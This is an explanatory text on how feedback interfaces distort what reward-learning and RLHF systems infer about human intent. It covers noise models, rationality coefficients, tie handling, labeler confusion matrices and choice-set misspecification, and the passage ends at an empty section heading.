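# Separating interface limitations from what people want in human feedback

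## How a feedback channel stands between a person and a learner

Many AI systems learn what to do from human feedback. A user taps a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a paid labeler picks the better of two summaries, or an operator steers a robot arm with a joystick, and an algorithm then adjusts the system toward whatever people seem to favor. The algorithm only has a record of what people want, made through a device or form with its own limits, such as a joystick that moves along two axes or a rating scale that stops at ten. Some patterns in the record come from these limits rather than from what people want. An algorithm that cannot tell the difference will train the system to reproduce those patterns as if people wanted them.

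A person's *intent* is what they want the system to do or be, whether or not they can express it. The *feedback channel* is everything between that intent and the learner's record: what the person sees, what they can enter, and how the system stores it. An *interface artifact* is a pattern that the channel produces in feedback, and that would change if the channel changed while the person's intent stayed the same.

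Researchers have studied the learning algorithms much more closely than the feedback channel. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, describes interface design as more of an art than a science, since few people have measured how small changes to a screen alter what users do. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a 360-participant comparison of six ways to ask for an opinion, and argues that measuring preferences is an interface design problem before it is a modeling problem.

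### From intent to record

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Their intent is to get two sentences of advice that will not ruin the wool.

The assistant could produce an enormous number of answers, but the product samples two and shows them side by side, and quite possibly neither is what the person had in mind. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides this half of the channel, which carries outputs to the person, into three steps: sampling some outputs, turning them into something a person can look at, and displaying them. The second step hardly matters for short texts but matters a good deal when comparing two long computer programs, because most people cannot judge them by reading the raw code.

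The interface also limits which signals a person can send. If the screen has two buttons, one for each answer, the person cannot enter "both of these would felt the wool" or "the right one, but only just". When they click the right-hand button, the system stores the question, the two answers and a single mark. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call the stored values a measurement and describe a translation step that turns it into a target (the behavior that the feedback is about) and a value. For a button, the translation is trivial. For a spoken remark, it might be a program that sorts the remark into negative, neutral or positive and discards the rest.

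Real systems lose information at different points along this path. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared short clips of a simulated agent. According to Shi, they could choose left, right, a tie, or "can't tell", but Shi describes the resulting feedback as a binary preference, which cannot record "can't tell". Some early work on chat models used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. Labelers could express how strongly they felt, but Lambert points out that the training step still reduced each rating to which answer won. The labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the training procedure split each ranking into pairs, so one ranking of nine became 36 comparisons.

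### What the learner builds from the record

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to an outcome or a stretch of behavior, with higher numbers for better ones. A thermostat's reward function is easy to write. Lambert's version gives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write the equivalent rule for a helpful answer about a wool rug. Researchers still use a reward function to represent the person's intent, assuming that some such rule would reproduce the person's judgments. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist where preferences are subjective and inconsistent, as with taste.

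A *reward model* is a learned estimate of the reward function. For chat systems, it is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score per answer. Training commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The channel can therefore carry the same record from someone who found both answers terrible and someone who found both excellent.

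*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect human preferences between its answers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. They then generate new answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't judge the answers in this last step, so they can't object when training favors something the feedback channel introduced into the reward model.

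Robots more often learn from *demonstrations*, recordings of a person doing the task. The operator may control the robot from a distance (*teleoperation*) or guide its arm by hand (*kinesthetic teaching*). In kinesthetic teaching, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the system records the joint positions, the pose of the arm's tip and the gripper commands. A learner can copy the recorded motion directly or look for a reward function under which that motion would have been a good choice (*inverse reinforcement learning*). The channel also shapes demonstrations, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes as the product of what the control interface allows and what the recording preserves. When *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand guidance, a joystick and hand gestures on the same manipulation tasks, hand guidance was generally the easiest and most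 efficient, especially for tasks that required precise alignment.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many seemingly different kinds of feedback, such as button presses, pushes and recorded motions. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice that the person made, approximately well, from a set of options.

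The formula needs two ingredients besides the reward function r. The *choice set* C holds the signals that the person could have given at that moment. The *grounding* ψ maps each signal to the behavior it refers to, because a reward function can score a robot's path but cannot score a button press or a sentence. Jeon and colleagues write ξ for a trajectory, meaning a complete run of behavior. The probability of observing signal c is then

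$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The formula uses an expectation 𝔼 because a signal may refer to several possible behaviors. "Avoid the rug", for example, fits every path that stays off the rug. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably people pick the better option. If two behaviors are worth 2 and 1, a person picks the better one half the time when β is 0, about 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Someone has to choose or estimate β, and a single number can hide several different kinds of error.

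The algorithm learns from a signal by applying Bayes' rule to the formula. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed signal under that candidate, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If β is very large, this in effect keeps only the reward functions that rank the chosen option at least as high as every other option in C. Four common types of feedback fit this formula as follows.

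| Feedback | Choice set | What a choice refers to | What a fully reliable choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors on the screen | The behavior itself | The chosen one has at least as much reward as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself | No other possible trajectory has more reward |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point | No other push would have led to a better path |
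| Rating of +1 or −1 | The two marks | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person had expected | After +1, what the robot did is at least as good as what the person expected; after −1, the reverse |

Comparison is the simplest case because the options are on the screen and the grounding is trivial. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. But the choice of pair limits what anyone can learn from the comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room containing a rug. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, the learner discards every reward function under which walking over the rug is good. It learns nothing about whether reaching the goal matters, because both paths end there.

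A demonstration is more informative because the person implicitly rejects every alternative, including paths that never reach the destination. Nobody sees that set of alternatives, so the learner has to assume it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inference worse.

A learner can draw different conclusions about a person from the same physical correction, depending on these assumptions. When a person shoves a robot arm sideways, the learner can treat the shove as the best of all possible shoves, as in the table, or as a comparison showing only that the person prefers the new path to the old one. Jeon and colleagues describe both readings.

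Ratings fit the choice formula least well. The +1 and −1 scheme is based on studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, but a ten-point scale has no such ready basis. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the reward model by minimizing the squared error between its total for a stretch of behavior and the rating given. This treats the rating as a direct measurement, so a person who would have gone above ten if the scale had allowed it is recorded as giving a ten.

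Types of feedback also differ in how much ambiguity they leave about the reward function. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used a small simulated world to measure the volume of reward functions still consistent with each type of feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Even unlimited feedback leaves some ambiguity if it all comes from one environment.

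The framework is useful here because it separates the person's intent, represented by the reward function r, from the channel, described by C and ψ. In ordinary use, though, the designer fixes C and ψ in advance and the algorithm fits only r. If the designer has described the channel wrongly, the algorithm still returns an answer, but the error ends up in r and looks like something the person wanted.

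### Four sources of error

A signal can misrepresent intent for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A slip is an accidental input, such as tapping thumbs-down on a phone when you meant to tap the thumbs-up beside it. If slips are rare and equally likely in both directions, more data averages them out. With one label in ten flipped at random, nine in ten still favor the better answer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues assumed this error rate in their simulated feedback. Slips become an interface limitation when the device makes some of them more likely than others, as with a joystick that drifts to the left. The errors then all lean the same way, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

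Sometimes a feedback channel doesn't offer the signal a person needs to give. Suppose a diner loved the food but it arrived an hour late, and the delivery app offers only a single star rating. The diner's best available choice is three stars, which describes neither the food nor the delivery well. This is entirely an interface limitation, because the diner made no error and more care would not have helped.

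Some misleading feedback comes from a person's own mistake. A reader might approve a confident answer about a medicine because they misremember the dose. Someone guiding a robot arm across a table might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the arm pass too close to a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from this second kind of mistake: people can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching covers some aspects of a task better than others. Changing the interface would not prevent most of these mistakes, so they are not interface limitations. The distinction is less clear when the screen hid a fact the person needed.

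A labeler who has no view on which of two routine greetings is better, but must choose, may click the left one to get to the next item. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such answers *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people form on the spot, which still carry some information, and from failures of the measuring instrument. Although the missing opinion is a fact about the person, the demand for an answer is a limitation of the form that designers can remove. When surveys add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers shifts dramatically.

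### One button, four complaints

Collecting more data helps least when a signal is missing. For example, suppose a chat product has one thumbs-down button, but its users have four complaints about its answers: they are too long, wrong, rude, or off-topic.

*Expressiveness* is the number of different intents that a channel can convey with different signals. Users here have five things to express, the four complaints and "no complaint", but only two signals, press and no press. Two signals carry at most one bit per answer, and the button uses that capacity to separate unhappy users from the rest. Telling four equally common complaints apart would take another two bits.

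Suppose that 40% of complaints are about length, 30% about errors, 20% about rudeness and 10% about straying from the topic, and that an annoyed user presses the button with the same probability q whatever the annoyance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given press was about length is 0.4q divided by q, which is 0.4, the same as before the press. The factor q cancels for every complaint, however many presses the learner sees. Things can get worse if the press rates differ. If half of the offended users press but only one in twenty of those who found the answer too long, rudeness produces five times as many presses as length, although it is half as common. A learner that does not know the two rates cannot correct for them.

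In Jeon and colleagues' terms, a thumbs-down means that the person expected a better answer than the one they got. The four users each expected a different answer (a shorter one, a correct one, a polite one, a relevant one), but the channel doesn't record what any of them expected.

The learner can partly work out what prompted the presses, because it usually knows which answer drew each one. It can check whether long answers draw more presses than short ones that are equally accurate, polite and relevant. This comparison depends on variation in the answers the product displayed, so it fails when flaws occur together, for instance when the long answers are also the ones that wander off topic. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows more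 generally, for several kinds of feedback, that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same demonstrations, or exactly the same preferences between trajectories, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

The same paper points out that ambiguity is not a problem when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Developers don't need to know why answers were unpopular if they use the button only to withdraw them, but they do if they use it to train the model to write better ones. If the reward model learns to penalize length, the users who complained about errors will get shorter wrong answers, and the developers may well conclude that their users like brevity.

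Four labeled buttons would separate the complaints, and four checkboxes would also let a user report two at once. The record would look quite different even though the users and their wishes were the same, which shows that the merged complaints are an artifact of the interface. But a wider channel only raises the limit on what users can report. Users of a chat assistant can already type any complaint they like, yet *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback, some of it just the word "wrong".

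## Noise models of human input

People sometimes pick the option they like less, so a learner needs to model the errors in their signals. A *noise model* does this by assuming a probability for each signal given the person's intent. The learner can treat an interface artifact as error only if the noise model has a parameter for it.

### The logistic model of comparisons

With the rationality coefficient β included, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person picks A over B becomes

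$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$$

The only error this model allows is picking the lower-scoring answer, which becomes more common as the two scores get closer. With β at 1, the model predicts that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Any consistent tendency to pick one answer counts as a preference under this model.

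Because β multiplies the reward gap, comparisons alone cannot separate the two. A gap of 2 with β at 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with β at 2. Estimating β requires fixing the scale of the rewards in some other way.

Suppose labelers pick A 75% of the time. With β = 1, the model converts this into a gap of 1.1 between A and the alternative. The same 75% could arise if everyone mildly prefers A, if half of the labelers always pick A and the other half have no opinion and click at random, or if nobody has an opinion and A is in a part of the screen that attracts three clicks in four. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the whole family of models that includes Bradley-Terry does not separate a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from variation that follows wording or presentation order.

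### A fixed chance of a flipped label

Under the logistic model, people almost never get an easy pair wrong. In practice they make slips on easy pairs too. A simple extension adds a constant probability ε that the record shows the opposite of what the person chose. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, the record shows A with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

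If the true gap and β are both 1, people choose the better answer 73.1% of the time. If one label in ten is flipped, the better answer's recorded share falls to 68.5%, and a learner that ignores the flips infers a gap of about 0.78. It underestimates the preference but gets the direction right, as it will for any gap if the flip rate ε is below one half. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more, so no single value of β corrects them all. A true gap of 5, for example, comes out as 2.14, because no answer's recorded share can exceed 90% when a tenth of the labels flip.

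A learner that knows ε can correct for the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If L(A, B) is the training loss when A is the recorded winner, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

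With ε at 0.1, the learner multiplies the loss for each recorded choice by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite choice. On average, this cancels the effect of the flipped labels. The denominator is zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Slips seem unlikely to account for a rate that high. The same paper reports that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and a flip model counts a minority opinion about such a prompt as an error.

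The common robustness test, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it, swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. Passing it shows only that a method tolerates random error, not the systematic errors an interface can cause. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair. It keeps Bradley-Terry as the model of what people intend and adds flipping as a second step, which is close to separating intent from the feedback channel. Letting the flip rate vary creates an ambiguity, because if more than half of the labels flip on some kind of pair, the apparent preference reverses, and one cannot tell from the labels alone whether that happened.

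### Ties and "can't tell"

Developers often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of the Llama 3 language models, whose developers dropped pairs of similar answers before training. Two much older models include ties as an outcome. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold α. If d is A's underlying score minus B's, A wins with probability σ(d − α), B wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the rest are ties. Davidson's 1970 model keeps the Bradley-Terry ratio of A's wins to B's wins and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities.

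The choice of noise model affects how a learner can safely treat ties. The table assumes that the true gap is 1 and that judges call a tie half the time when two answers are equally good.

| Model of the judge | A wins | B wins | Tie | Inferred gap if ties are dropped | Inferred gap if a tie is half a win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 10.9% | 41.5% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

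Dropping ties exaggerates the estimated preference if judges call a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, but doesn't distort it if they follow Davidson's model. Counting each tie as half a win for each option, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports as the practice in earlier chatbot rankings, shrinks the estimated preference in both cases, though neither method changes which option comes out ahead.

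When Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs to the training data for translation and summarization, ordinary DPO got worse, while versions built on the two tie models did not. But they picked the near-ties with automatic scores, so nobody in the experiment pressed a tie button. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also lists the lack of human data with ties as a limitation.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used human labels on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model divides the range of possible reward gaps between two responses with cut points, and the level a labeler enters depends on where the gap, plus some noise, falls among them. The model learns the cut points together with the rewards. It predicted 30% of levels exactly, compared with at most 16% when the cut points were fitted afterwards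 to a finished reward model.

The middle level in this scheme covers both "about equal" and "unsure". When a rater chooses it, all of these tie models move the two answers' scores closer together. This is right if the rater finds both answers equally good, but wrong if they could not follow the code in either, because then their choice gives no information about the difference in quality. The models cannot distinguish these cases because the form records both as the same response.

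Cut points can absorb some systematic distortions. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, the average score on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 even with every label shifted, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. When they replaced labels at random, results held up with a quarter of the labels replaced but declined beyond that. The systematic shift did less damage because the model's cut points could adjust to it.

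A version with separate cut points for each direction can represent labelers who favor the answer on the left. The symmetric version usually scored better, which Afsharrad and colleagues interpret as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But the symmetric version also has half as many cut points to fit, so its better scores are weak evidence that the labelers didn't favor one side.

### A separate beta for each type of feedback

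Steering through a maze under time pressure is harder than choosing between two finished routes, so using one β for both seems wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of how much this matters. The study covered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person sees a planned path and picks the moment to halt it. It used Jeon and colleagues' choice formula for all three, in a ten-by-ten grid of colored tiles where the reward depended on the colors a path crossed.

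To estimate β, they gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that served it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. In simulation, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough for an accurate estimate. The learner then used the fitted β to infer a new reward from five more pieces of feedback. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the usual default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

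Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. Under the true reward function, a learner that assumes a β of 1 gives that choice a 27% chance, while one that assumes a β of 5 gives it 0.7%. With the higher β, a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function, and the learner moves to one under which the slip was correct. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β after such a mistake. They also proved that if a person never errs, the true reward remains among the most likely candidates whatever β the learner assumes, so a β that is too low only makes the learner less certain.

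They therefore advise choosing a low β when in doubt, though their own experiments qualify this. Underestimating β distorted the size of the inferred rewards, even where it did not affect the resulting behavior. It also led a learner that chose its own questions to choose worse ones. This happened when the learner assumed a β of 1 for everything, but the true β was 10 for simulated comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations.

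Which type of feedback is worth asking for also depends on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were unreliable, even with the same β for both. An unreliable demonstrator chooses among a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison can limit the same person's choice to two paths that differ in the respect that matters. Larian and colleagues' finding that a few demonstrations leave the least ambiguity therefore depends on people giving them competently.

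Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some fixed on the most intense moment of a path, and some were optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β helped with the first two biases, although a learner that used the true bias model often did much better. For simulated people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best-fitting value differed between reward functions, and under strong optimism all the candidate rewards fit the behavior about equally badly.

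In the human experiment, seven participants gave demonstrations with arrow keys in an interface that ran at six steps a second. The marker kept sliding in its last direction whenever they failed to press a key in time. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, a trace of each path and a count of the steps on each color. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped more when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

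The same people were unreliable through one interface and reliable through the other, so the β for demonstrations largely measured the effect of the arrow keys. It measured this crudely, because a marker that keeps sliding produces overshoots, which have a direction that β can represent only as imprecision. The study was also small, and the researchers had assigned the rewards that participants pursued. Calibration is harder when nobody knows the reward in advance.

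### A separate beta for each person

More recent work on chat systems focuses on differences between labelers. *PEBS* (2026) points out that standard training drops the labeler's identity and fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate one shared reward function and a β that depends on labelers' traits, such as age and familiarity with language models. They fix the weight of one trait to set the scale of the rewards.

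The PRISM dataset contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In this dataset, estimated rationality was higher than in the baseline groups by 0.28 for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.01 for fluent English speakers.

Liu and colleagues interpret these numbers as reliability, but the formula measures agreement with the shared reward function. A group with consistent but unusual tastes would get a low β, and the learner would give its opinions less weight. The numbers may also reflect the interface, because PRISM participants scored answers and Liu and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. People who use a scale differently will produce different comparisons. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion judgments, estimates each annotator's reliability together with a margin for ties. It cautions that its reliability coefficient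 is a model estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy.

### Confusion matrices

A single reliability number cannot describe a labeler who errs mostly in one direction. The model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can. It gives each labeler j a *confusion matrix*, which holds the probability of entering label k when the true label is t:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = P(\text{labeler } j \text{ enters } k \mid \text{the truth is } t)$$

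A labeler might click left 95% of the time when the left answer is better and 40% of the time when the right answer is better. A left click is then weak evidence, because it is only 2.4 times as likely when the left answer is better as when the right one is. A right click is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 12 in favor of the right answer. A model that used only the labeler's average accuracy, 77.5%, would give both clicks the same weight. On this point, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts Dawid and Skene's model with GLAD, a simpler alternative that assumes symmetric errors and estimates one ability per labeler and one difficulty per item.

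Nobody observes the true labels, so the procedure alternates between two estimates. It uses the current matrices to compute how probable each true label is for each item, then uses those probabilities to recount how often each labeler entered each label. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to chatbot training with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. They drop pairs that come out as ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable labelers agree, so a three-to-two vote counts less than a unanimous one. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with the standard methods they tested.

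The model assumes one true preference per pair and treats every label that differs from it as an error. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to force a single correct answer, but a labeler who disagrees on principle will still look unreliable.

A more serious weakness for interface artifacts is that the matrices are estimated from disagreement between labelers. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that labelers err independently, but a shared screen can easily bias them all in the same direction. They then agree more often, and the procedure counts their shared errors as correct labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, starting the procedure from 400 items that humans had labeled. Such human labels can expose a shared bias, but only if they were collected in a way that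 doesn't introduce the same bias.

### Random error and a constant push

Suppose one of two answers is better by 0.3, but the interface adds a fixed bias of 0.5 toward the other, perhaps because the other always appears where people click first. With β at 1, the better answer wins with probability σ(0.3 − 0.5), or 45%. A learner that does not model the bias infers a gap of −0.2, which has the wrong sign. More data makes this error look more certain, because 45% is one standard error from an even split after 100 comparisons and ten standard errors away after 10,000.

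When labelers are more likely to pick the worse answer than the better one, asking more of them about each pair makes the majority vote less accurate. If each labeler independently has a 45% chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right 41% of the time with five labelers and about 16% of the time with 101.

Lowering β only delays the mistake. If a learner is choosing between two hypotheses, that the first answer is ahead by 0.3 or behind by 0.3, each comparison moves the log-odds by 0.3β toward the hypothesis that favors the winning answer, and the average drift is 0.03β per comparison toward the wrong hypothesis. With β at 1, the learner is practically certain of the wrong hypothesis after a thousand comparisons. With β at 0.1, the odds in its favor are 20 to 1 after a thousand comparisons, and the learner becomes equally certain after ten thousand.

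Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, show the same effect in a full training run. They took questions that tempt people into known reasoning errors and simulated labelers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. This is a flip rate of 75%, well past the point where the sign reverses. The language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training and about 1.7% after training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

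Horter and colleagues then set β separately for each comparison, using a second language model to judge whether the chosen answer looked biased, and accuracy rose to 67.6%. The improvement came from outside information, supplied by the judge, about which labels to distrust. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

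These labels were simulated, but real errors also appear to favor one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers from human data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If errors were equally likely in either direction, removing them would have moved the averages far less. But removing labelers also removes their opinions, so part of the shift may reflect whose views were left.

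Lowering β is safe when an interface makes people less precise without biasing them toward any option. Examples are a joystick that jitters around the intended direction, buttons so small that people press the wrong one equally often in either direction, and a timer that rushes every choice equally. The learner needs more data but usually learns the right ranking.

Some interface limitations bias input in a consistent direction, and lowering β hides this bias without removing it from the inferred reward. Examples include a joystick that drifts left, a screen position that attracts clicks, a missing option, and a thumbs-down button that offended users press far more readily than bored ones. Each can make people look irrational under their true reward function, so calibration may well produce a low β, and the designer may conclude that users are careless when the interface caused the errors.

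A low β limits the damage when the learner has a second source of feedback. Suppose the learner in the example above also had comparisons from a screen without the push. If both screens had a β of 1, it would need about two-thirds as many of these as pushed comparisons to outweigh the pushed ones. If it gave the pushed screen a β of 0.1 and kept the other at 1, it would need only about one-fifteenth as many as the pushed ones. But the designer would first have to know which screen to distrust.

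## Options people lacked and events they could not see

A noise model describes the errors people make when choosing among their options, but the learner also needs to know what those options were. In the choice formula, the learner compares a person's choice with everything in the assumed choice set and treats each unchosen option as one the person rejected. This is a mistake if the person never had that option.

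### The peanut shopper

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the mistake with a robot that watches a shopper buy peanuts. The store stocks an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper saw both packs and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

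A made-up example shows how far this can mislead a learner. Suppose two types of shopper are equally common. One type likes flashy packaging and values the flashy pack at 1 and the plain pack at 0, while the other wants value for money and has the opposite values. With β at 2, a shopper who sees both packs picks the one they prefer 88% of the time. If a shopper buys the flashy pack and the learner assumes they saw both, then by Bayes' rule the learner's belief that this shopper likes flashy packaging rises from 50% to 88%.

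If the shopper needed peanuts and saw only the flashy pack, either type of shopper would have bought it. The purchase is then no evidence of their type, so the learner's belief should stay at 50%. If the learner instead assigned a 50% chance to the shopper having seen the plain pack, its belief would rise to 63%.

More data makes the mistake worse. If a learner assumes the shopper saw both packs, each further purchase multiplies its odds that the shopper likes flashy packaging by 7.4. After three purchases from the same shelf, it puts the probability at 99.8%.

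The same problem arises when a feedback form lacks an option. If labelers cannot mark "both answers are wrong", but the learner is designed as if they could, it will treat every choice between two wrong answers as evidence that the chosen one was acceptable.

### Five ways to get the options wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the person had access to the best option and how the learner's assumed set of options differs from the real one. The best option is the one with the highest value under the person's true reward function across both sets. If the person picks an option outside the assumed set, the learner can detect the error and fall back on a safe behavior. The classes therefore cover only errors that the learner cannot detect this way.

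| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | What the learner assumes they could choose | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of their real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All their real options, plus some they lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of their real options, plus some they lacked | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All their real options, plus some they lacked, including the best | 0.23 |
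| B3 | No | Some of their real options, plus some they lacked, including the best | 2.06 |

There is no B1, because a learner that assumes only real options cannot include one the person lacked. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a learner given the real options, so it is negative when the error happens to increase reward.

The regret figures come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares. An agent started in the corner opposite the goal, and the reward depended on the lava it crossed, the steps it took and whether it reached the goal. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, which gave 24 runs per class. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path available to them.

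Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the agent did. A few disastrous runs account for B3's high mean of 2.06. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. The B3 mean is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because there were few runs and some had extreme values.

B3 is dangerous because the learner's set can leave out everything the person turned down. In one simulated case, the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. When the learner's set contained both of these paths and some better ones (B2), the learner still inferred that lava was bad, but it wrongly inferred that the person liked long paths, because the set included shorter ones with the same amount of lava. When the set left out the rejected path (B3), the chosen path was the longest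 in the set and crossed the most lava. The best explanation was then that the person wanted long paths and lava, when they wanted to avoid both.

In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues tested a more realistic error. They simulated a person who took the word "goal" to mean the place where a demonstration has to end. The best path avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so this person never considered it and demonstrated a long path through lava. The learner treated the lava-free path as one the person had considered and rejected, and had a regret of 0.67. With a real person, clearer instructions might prevent this misunderstanding, which would make it an interface limitation.

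### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also proved that assuming the wrong choice set does no harm on average if every pairing of a real set with an assumed set is as likely as the reverse pairing, and the person makes the same choice from either set. Swapping the two sets leaves the feedback unchanged and turns any loss into an equal gain, so expected regret is zero. This is why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly.

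Interface limitations tend to violate both conditions. A missing button removes an option from the person's set, but a designer who forgets this leaves the option in the learner's set. The reverse error, where people have a button the designer does not know about, is much rarer. And if people would have pressed the missing button, their choice from the learner's set would differ from the choice they actually made.

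### Assuming too many options or too few

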